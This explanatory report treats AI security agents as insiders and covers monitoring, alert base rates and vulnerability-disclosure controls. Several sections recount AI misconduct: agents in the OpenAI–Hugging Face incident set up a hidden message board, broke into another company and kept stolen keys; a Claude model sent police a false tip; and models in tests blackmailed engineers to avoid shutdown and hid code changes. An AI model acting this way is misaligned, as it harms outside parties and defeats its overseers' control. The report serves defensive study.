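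The provider approves the organisation but does not assess each employee, so only the administrator approves an employee's access. At the bank, a single workspace owner can turn on Daybreak Red for a new user. The bank can assign the role to a group in its own identity system and require two approvals to join that group. The owner could still bypass the group by changing the role directly, so the bank should alert someone outside the owner's team to any such change.

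## Insider threats when the user works through an AI

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else misuses. Requiring two approvals does not stop an employee who works within an approved scope and then sells what the AI agent finds. Organisations have long run programmes to deter insiders and catch them early, but they designed those programmes for people who open files and type commands themselves.

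### The standard insider-threat programme

Much of the usual advice on insider threats comes from CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices, based on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

Such a programme starts with screening people before hiring them and staying alert to worrying behaviour afterwards. It then applies need to know, so that even a trusted employee sees only the information their work requires. Behaviour monitoring compares what people do with what is normal for them, such as their hours and the number of files they open. Staff learn what to report about a colleague and to whom. When someone leaves or changes jobs, the organisation removes their access.

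The last step matters because so many insiders are leaving their jobs. The most common sources of stress in CERT's incidents were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), compared with 55 for a change of job within the organisation. Software also misses some thefts because insiders don't always take data electronically. Email was the most common method, with 141 incidents, but insiders used paper in 80 and word of mouth in 42. These figures cover only insiders who ended up in court, so careful ones are probably under-represented.

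NIST's control for insider threats, PM-12, calls for a programme with an incident team drawn from several disciplines. Open Security Architecture's *PM-12 Insider Threat Program* explains that the programme should collect technical and non-technical information in one place. US organisations that handle classified information must have such a programme, and NIST suggests others can use the same standards. UpGuard's *PM-12* lists further requirements, including a senior official in charge, monitoring of the organisation's computers and regular self-assessments.

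At the bank, the network team might know that an analyst copied a finding, while her manager knows that she has resigned. Neither fact is alarming alone, but someone who knew both would probably ask her about the copying.

### Peter Williams and the eight stolen components

On 24 February 2026 a US judge sentenced Peter Williams, an Australian, to 87 months in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he had admitted stealing eight exploit components from his employer over three years and selling them to a Russian broker that openly advertises reselling exploits to customers including the Russian government. The employer had meant the components only for the US government and selected allies. CyberScoop identifies the employer as Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of the defence company L3Harris.

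Williams signed several contracts with the broker, which paid him in cryptocurrency for the components and offered further payments for support. He spent the money on holidays, watches, jewellery and property. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, although a prosecutor put the price at up to $4 million. The higher figure may include payments he never received. He admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

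Screening was unlikely to catch him. Lawfare reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s and rose to general manager at Trenchant. The thefts began in 2022, so even a perfect check at hiring would have been years out of date. Revoking access when employees leave would not have helped either, because he stole the components while he worked there.

An alarm triggered by the volume of material taken would also have been nearly useless, since eight components in three years is about one every four and a half months. Expensive watches are a weak sign of wrongdoing when the buyer is a well-paid executive. Any junior staff who suspected him would have needed a way to report their boss to someone he did not manage.

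Limiting access to people who need it for their work looks more promising. A general manager has to know what the company sells, but seldom needs a copy of the working code. If the company had required a stated reason each time someone opened a component, and had sent the records to a reviewer outside Williams's control, he would have had to invent a convincing reason for each of the eight components or find an accomplice.

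### What changes when an agent does the work

Williams could sell only what his skilled colleagues had built. Someone in his position with access to a reduced-safeguard model could ask it for new exploits without taking any existing files. The company would have to monitor what its staff create with the model, in addition to watching for theft.

Baselines for normal user activity also stop working. Suppose the bank's analyst normally opens 60 files between nine and six, and her agent opens 10,000 overnight. A traditional monitor would flag this as likely theft, even though it is normal for an agent. If the bank raises the alarm threshold to 10,000 files to prevent these false alarms, the analyst can copy 9,000 files herself without being detected by it.

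Giving the agent its own identity solves part of this problem, because the bank can then keep two baselines. The analyst's baseline covers the prompts she types and the files she opens herself, and the agent's covers what is normal for a given kind of task. Her working hours are still of some use, because a new sign-in at 3 a.m. by someone who never works nights is worth checking, even though agent activity at that hour means little.

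Gardner and colleagues advise organisations to work out how each user could "use their permission and knowledge to cause damage". Lack of skill used to rule out some suspects, but Anthropic engineers without security training can get a working exploit overnight by using AI, so the assessment now depends on permission alone. The bank should assess a trainee with access to Daybreak Red as it would an expert. It also can't treat a sudden improvement in someone's work as suspicious, because it bought the tool to improve people's work.

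Better signals are what the agent is working on and where the results go. For example, an agent might test software that the bank does not use, or the analyst might open findings from a project that is not hers. A long run that ends without a logged finding is a much weaker signal, because most runs find nothing.

### The user, a thief or the agent

Suppose the bank's firewall blocks an upload at 2.10 a.m. The analyst's agent was trying to send a crash report to a public file-sharing site. She may have told it to, someone else may be using her account, or the agent may have gone beyond its instructions. The bank needs several kinds of record to tell these explanations apart:

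| Record | The analyst did it | Someone has her account | The agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and device | Her key and laptop | A new device or address, or a copied session | Her key and laptop |
| Prompts | Ask for the upload or prepare for it | Ask for the upload or prepare for it | Ask only for the agreed test |
| Parent of the upload | Leads back to that prompt | Leads back to that prompt | Leads to a file, a tool result or another agent's message |
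| Her whereabouts | Fit the times of the prompts | May show that she could not have typed them | Prove little |

The sign-in record mainly separates the analyst from a thief, and the prompts and parent actions separate both from the agent.

Some cases will remain unclear. Malware on the analyst's laptop produces a normal device record, so investigators would have to examine the laptop. The analyst might also give a vague instruction, such as "share the results with whoever needs them", and blame the agent for the upload. If a hidden instruction in a source file caused the upload, the agent exceeded what the analyst asked, but whoever wrote the instruction was steering it. The code server's history would show who added the instruction, and it might have been the analyst.

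The bank should stop the agent and cancel its tokens before trying to decide who was responsible, because that is the right first step whether it was the analyst, someone who stole her account, or the agent itself. Someone should then phone the analyst on a number the bank already has, because a thief may be reading her messages. After that, a dishonest analyst is a matter for lawyers and human resources, a stolen account needs new credentials, and an agent that misbehaved needs tighter limits before anyone runs it again.

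### Why about 99 in 100 alerts are false

Before any of this, staff have to pick out the alerts worth investigating. Suppose the staff of a large company run 2,000 AI sessions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. On an average day it produces

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.95 = 0.19 \text{ real alerts}$$

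$$2{,}000 \times \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \approx 20 \text{ false alerts}$$

About 1% of alerts (0.19 of 20.19 a day) would therefore be real. The security team would read roughly 20 alerts a day and find a real one about every five days. By then, many people would be closing alerts without much thought, as tired users do with permission requests.

The table shows what happens if the company changes one thing at a time. The figures for the second check and the decoy are assumptions.

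| Detector | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Catches every malicious session | 0.20 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.19 | 2 | 8.7% |
| Adds a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 0.17 | 1 | 15% |
| Uses only a decoy that catches 20% and wrongly flags one in 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% |

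Nearly all alerts come from honest sessions, so catching more malicious ones barely changes the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting false alarms helps much more, and one way to do this is to alert on broken rules instead of unusual behaviour. A connection to a server outside the written scope is easier to judge than "more activity than usual".

The second check could compare each flagged session with the approved test plan. It can work as well as the table suggests only if it makes different mistakes from the first check, so asking another model to read the same prompts may achieve less.

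A decoy is something that nobody has an honest reason to touch, such as a fake finding in the store. It misses most insiders, but an alert from it is usually worth an immediate phone call. The company has to keep its AI agents away from the decoy, or an agent that searches the whole store will trigger it by accident. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

Reviewing several sessions together also helps, because an honest tester may set off one alert in a month by chance, but five alerts about the same unapproved target are much harder to explain as accidents. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company tries to judge many prompts and answers as a group.

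Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for rare events in about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 17 years without a break. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe.

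A detector's 95% detection rate applies only to the sessions it receives. An earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. That selection left out some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, so the search missed one of the four incidents. The missed incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it in August.

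### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as a failure of controls

In July 2026, OpenAI staff investigated several real alerts. The company still took until 19 July to stop agents that had broken into another company's systems, and it did not discover the break-in until the next day.

The weakness began with a credential for the internal package store, which agents in many separate research tasks shared. It let them fetch software and also write files that other agents could read. In May they began using those files as a message board, and they didn't have to break into anything to do so. Staff could not cancel one agent's login without affecting the others.

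OpenAI's technical report describes four occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the store |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to a security evaluation and the message board | The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
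| 5 July | An alert after the store failed, then evidence of an unauthorised administrator | Staff took the store offline, cancelled credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of accounts linked to the store | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July than they had in June. They removed the shared credential from new tasks, blocked the flaw that the agents had used and reported it to the store's maker. But they mostly treated the problem as faulty software. The same models went back to work two days later, still facing tasks they could not solve, and found another way out.

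Staff had noticed the message board in May and again in June, but the managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet understand it or why it mattered. PM-12's central team exists to prevent this kind of gap. A model behaviour researcher might have seen agents cooperating across separate tasks, and a security specialist might have seen an intruder with administrator rights. Someone who knew both facts would have had a strong reason to keep the evaluations off.

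Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, then announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This confirmation helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

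The agents' access also outlasted the break-in. On 13 July they stole the key that the rebuilt store used to sign its access tokens. On 19 July agents from a different model found a copy that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator rights. An insider programme faces the same problem when an employee leaves, because disabling their account is not enough if they have left a working copy of the master key in a shared folder.

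Besides strengthening isolation, OpenAI is now extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to every task in which a model can use tools, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. A new escalation plan will define which events staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause or restart. The decision to restart deserves as much attention as the decision to pause, given what happened after 7 July.

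The new rule on pausing an activity after a severe alert would probably have changed the outcome in June, since the activity was real. But OpenAI was still developing its severity triggers in August, so June's network alert might not have qualified.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is reviewing its processes separately. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised the technical report for not reflecting on decision-making and safety culture. That seems fair, since the report gives the advice of 27 June in one sentence, without reasons. Two staff members of the research group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research provided an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they concentrated on the agents.

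### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A serious break-in eventually leaves evidence that someone will notice, but smaller unintended actions can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. They also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies.

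In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

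The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the effects of the cases in its report as minimal and much less serious than those of its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That is probably right about the outcome, though in this case it is in large part because the spam filter kept the tip from reaching the police.

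None of the three explanations for suspicious activity fully accounts for the tip. Nobody had stolen an account or asked for a false tip. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, and the model behaved badly within that gap. A technical limit that let it read pages but not submit forms would have closed the gap without relying on the model's judgement.

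Better monitoring of escapes might not have caught the tip either. In late August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But the Philadelphia task was supposed to use the internet, so the classifier probably would not have flagged it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

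An organisation that runs agents should decide in advance how quickly it will tell outsiders about a mistake. The bank could require notice within 72 hours of discovering that its agent has touched someone else's system, even if the harm looks small. The owner can often judge the harm better, but cannot look for it without knowing that something happened.

### How far an agent is an insider

CERT defines an insider threat as the potential for an individual who has or had authorised access to an organisation to use that access, deliberately or not, to harm it. Apart from the word "individual", this definition fits an AI agent well, because an agent has legitimate access, knows something about the organisation's systems and can do damage without hostile intent. Separate accounts, need-to-know restrictions, monitoring and prompt removal of access all apply to agents too.

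In some tests, AI models have behaved more like hostile employees. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In later case studies, Anthropic describes models that pursued their own aims against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a change to code. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing the blackmail seen in the 2025 experiments.

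Those were artificial situations, and the incidents of 2026 mostly had a more ordinary cause. OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to persistence, where Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The closest human equivalent is a contractor who breaks rules to finish a job.

An AI agent differs from a human insider in motive and deterrence. It has no salary or debts and doesn't resign, so the warning signs in CERT's data don't apply, and it has no career to lose. Screening also differs, because the bank can't learn much from an agent's past employers but can run the same model through a difficult test a thousand times. The bank can learn something about every copy of the model from the results. A flaw in one copy is also probably present in all of them.

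It is reasonable to treat an agent as an insider when setting its access, but people are still responsible for any damage it does, as they would be with a piece of equipment. If the agent acts on its own, the bank should ask who gave it the access and who ignored the alert, and should not automatically discipline the analyst whose name is on the session.

### Staff privacy

Monitoring an AI tool can reveal more about employees than monitoring their files. An analyst might ask the assistant she uses for work to explain a medical letter, improve her CV or draft a complaint about her manager. A detector that reads every prompt would collect all of this, and her manager might see its alerts.

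Gardner and colleagues advise insider programmes to involve lawyers and privacy staff early, and they discuss the difficulties that the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, can create. The law's rule on purpose may prevent the bank from feeding a detector with personnel records that it collected for something else. The bank should also collect only the data that the programme needs, to comply with the rule on data minimisation.

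The bank can reduce the problem by keeping full prompt records only for the workspace with reduced safeguards, and telling staff so. Approved teams already do their ordinary work with Daybreak off, so they can ask private questions in their ordinary accounts. The bank still needs some monitoring of those accounts, but it can rely mainly on sign-ins and blocked connections.

Fewer false alarms also mean less intrusion for employees. A reviewer who read the prompts behind every alert from the original detector would read about 7,300 honest sessions a year. An automatic second check would cut that to about 365. The alerts could also leave out employees' names until a reviewer finds a reason to continue. Once an employee is named, she should see the records and have a chance to explain them, especially if her agent may have acted alone.

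Heavy monitoring may make insider incidents more likely, because a bank that reads its testers' private questions is unlikely to make them feel supported. Gardner and colleagues report that misbehaviour is less common where employees feel supported by their organisation, and one of the 22 practices is to use positive incentives. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that support prevents theft.

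The people who run the insider-threat programme also have privileged access. They can read colleagues' prompts, which may contain exploits as well as private details about illness or debt, and they know which behaviour triggers an alert. The bank should log each time they open a named person's records and have someone outside the team review the log, including the entries for the team's most senior manager.

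## Access to the flaws the tool has found

A thief can use a stolen finding without the AI model until users install a patch, so an unpatched finding can be as dangerous as the model itself. The model is more versatile because a finding works against only one piece of software, but this hardly matters to an attacker who wants to break into that software.

### Why a backlog raises the risk

The more findings are open at once, the more a single theft yields. If a team finds and fixes flaws at the same steady rate, the average number open is

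$$L = \lambda W$$

where $\lambda$ is the number found each week and $W$ is the number of weeks each one stays open. A team that finds 10 a week and takes two weeks to fix each has 20 open on a typical day. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug from Mythos Preview at two weeks, and reported that several Glasswing partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. At 100 a week the team would have 200 open, even if its repairs kept pace. If it could still fix only 10 a week, the backlog would grow by 90 every week.

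Repairs have not kept pace in open-source software. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

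That leaves 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. The true number is probably smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without independent review and may include false alarms, and Anthropic may miss some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

Keeping a finding secret does not stop other people from discovering the same flaw. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other researchers presumably found some of these while Anthropic's reports were pending, and an attacker could have found them too. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but took the count from Anthropic's public records.

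### The Bugzilla theft

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tracks bugs in a system called Bugzilla. Most of it is public, but only privileged users can see unfixed security flaws. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), an intruder broke into a privileged user's account. The user had apparently used the same password on another website, where a data breach exposed it. The intruder had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier.

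Bugzilla's logs showed which bugs the intruder had opened and when. There were 185 non-public bugs, of which 110 were private for reasons other than security, 22 were minor security issues and 53 were severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of the severe ones when the intruder read them. The other 10 stayed open for some time afterwards:

| Time from theft to fix | Severe bugs |
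|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Mozilla knew of one bug that an attacker had exploited to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. It patched that bug on 6 August 2015, and by 27 August it had fixed all the others that the intruder could have used. It had no data showing that anyone had exploited the other bugs, but this does not prove that nobody did.

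Fast patching had probably made about four in five of the severe bugs useless against an up-to-date browser by the time the intruder saw them. But the exploited bug was open for less than 36 days, so fixing bugs within a few weeks did not prevent the attack.

Mozilla closed the account, reset the passwords of all privileged users and made them use two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. Mozilla also reduced the number of privileged users and how much each could see, and began auditing their actions more closely. Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped this intruder. Narrower access also limits what can be seen by an insider such as Peter Williams, who already had a valid login.

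### One finding, from first report to publication

Suppose finding 12, the crash in the bank's payments app, comes from an open-source library that thousands of other companies use. The bank should store the exploit apart from the written description, with separate permissions, because most people who handle the finding need only the description.

| Step | Who needs to see it | What they need | When access should end |
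|---|---|---|---|
| First report | The analyst and a reviewer | Description and any exploit | When the analyst hands over to the reviewer |
| Validation | The reviewer or an outside testing firm | Description and exploit, on an isolated machine | When they record a verdict |
| Disclosure | The library's maintainer | Description and an input that triggers the crash | When the fix is out and tested |
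| Disclosure | The team that runs the payments app | Description and any workaround | When the app has the fix |
| Patch | The people who write and test the fix | Description and the triggering input | When the fix is out and tested |
| Publication | Everyone who uses the library | A short warning first, technical details later | No end date, since the information is public |

Ending people's access reduces what a thief can take from their accounts a year later, which was the weakness at Mozilla.

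A reviewer needs the exploit or a triggering input to confirm that a flaw is real. When Claude found its first Firefox vulnerability, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it in a separate virtual machine and two colleagues checked it. Anthropic then filed a report in Bugzilla with a description and a proposed patch. By that time Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged the researchers to submit their findings in bulk without validating each one. Bulk reporting gets flaws to the maintainer sooner, but it leaves more unfixed flaws in the maintainer's tracker, so an attacker who broke into it would find more to exploit.

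The maintainer can usually find the mistake from the input that triggers it. A full exploit that takes over a computer does little to help with the repair, so the bank should send one only if the maintainer needs it to judge how serious the flaw is. Severity ratings often differ. Garrity reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

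Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a timetable for sharing the flaws Anthropic finds. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the finding to an outside coordinator, who then also needs the description. For flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released, if sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, and the target falls to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

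A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act and reduces the time in which only a few insiders and anyone who stole the details know about the flaw. But some volunteers have asked Anthropic to slow its reports down, and publishing at the deadline without a patch gives attackers the details while users are still exposed. In June, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had still not published 10 findings that were past the 90-day limit.

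Releasing the patch also reveals information about the flaw, because a skilled reader can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. The bank should restrict access to its exploit during that time. Some users will still be running the old version afterwards, so the bank should then delete the exploit unless it needs it for testing.

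### Products that hide the model's raw output

A provider can also give customers a model's findings without giving them direct access to the model. Since 21 August 2026, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it.

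In Claude Security, the user picks a repository and the product scans it. The user receives a list of findings, each with a standard category of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. To work on the fix interactively, the user has to switch to a model the organisation can already use. A person must approve each patch.

Anthropic classifies other companies' security offerings by how much control they give the customer over the model:

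| Type | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The supplier's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The supplier's software | Set outputs for a defensive task, such as a patch or an alert | Open to applications, with data retention required |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly the raw output | Not yet available |

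In a managed service, a person can remove an exploit from a report before the customer sees it, but the supplier's staff may see exploits from every client. A constrained product relies on software to keep dangerous material out of the results, so it can work with fewer human readers.

Both arrangements prevent a customer from asking for an exploit, rewording the request after a refusal, or using the model to attack a live server. A thief with a customer's login faces the same limits. But the thief can still read the vulnerability reports, and a suggested fix typically shows which lines are wrong and which check is missing.

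Hiding the exploit gives less protection as models get better at writing exploits for known flaws. GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for more than half of the Linux vulnerabilities it had reproduced. A user with a detailed report and access to another capable model might therefore be able to recreate the hidden exploit.

Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but a dishonest customer might copy an open-source library into a repository and learn about flaws in software that other people use. The provider could reduce that risk by recognising well-known public code and also sending the findings to its maintainers.

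### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

Secrecy about findings can leave other defenders exposed. If two Glasswing partners use the same faulty library and only one has scanned it, the other needs a warning. Quartz reported that the programme's original terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme.

Anthropic changed those terms in May 2026. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026), the company said it had never had a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. Partners had asked for confidentiality before they shared sensitive findings, partly because they feared that attackers would target them, and Anthropic had written protections into their contracts. The new terms generally let partners reveal that they belong to Glasswing. Partners may also share findings, tools and code with other companies'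 security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure norms.

Wider sharing has a cost, because every recipient can leak. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $p$ of leaking a finding before the patch, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the details (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 2% for two recipients, about 40% for 50 and about 87% for 200, roughly the number of Glasswing partners after June's expansion. A partner should therefore send the details only to people who can fix the flaw or block attacks on it. Other users may only need to be told to switch off a feature until the patch arrives.

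Secrecy also makes a provider's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks outsiders to trust it. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this objection. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry first shows only a date and a hash of the finding. Anthropic adds the flaw's status and severity after reporting it, but names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check the published details against the hash.

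A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was real or serious. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed only 202.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is harder to handle than a bug in one program. No single maintainer can fix it, and replacing a widely used method can take years. A description of the weakness may also be as dangerous as an exploit, because the mathematical idea can be most of what an attacker needs.

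In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the attacks put no current users at risk.

On 2 December, the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to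 the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which aim to resist attacks by quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause.

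Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust cryptography only after experts have tried hard to break it. She adds that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument, have their own interest in continuing the research.

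Her objection applies much more to a pause than to a small team, which would limit who sees a finding without stopping the research. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A weakness that took enormous computing power to find might be easy to copy, so a rival could steal something it could not have found alone. That concern is serious if the US companies are far ahead, but much weaker if rivals are close to the same discoveries.

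Most organisations can protect themselves without knowing what the weaknesses are, by following the advice to move to the new standards. But secrecy makes the move harder to plan, because organisations that do not know which methods are affected cannot easily decide which systems to replace first.
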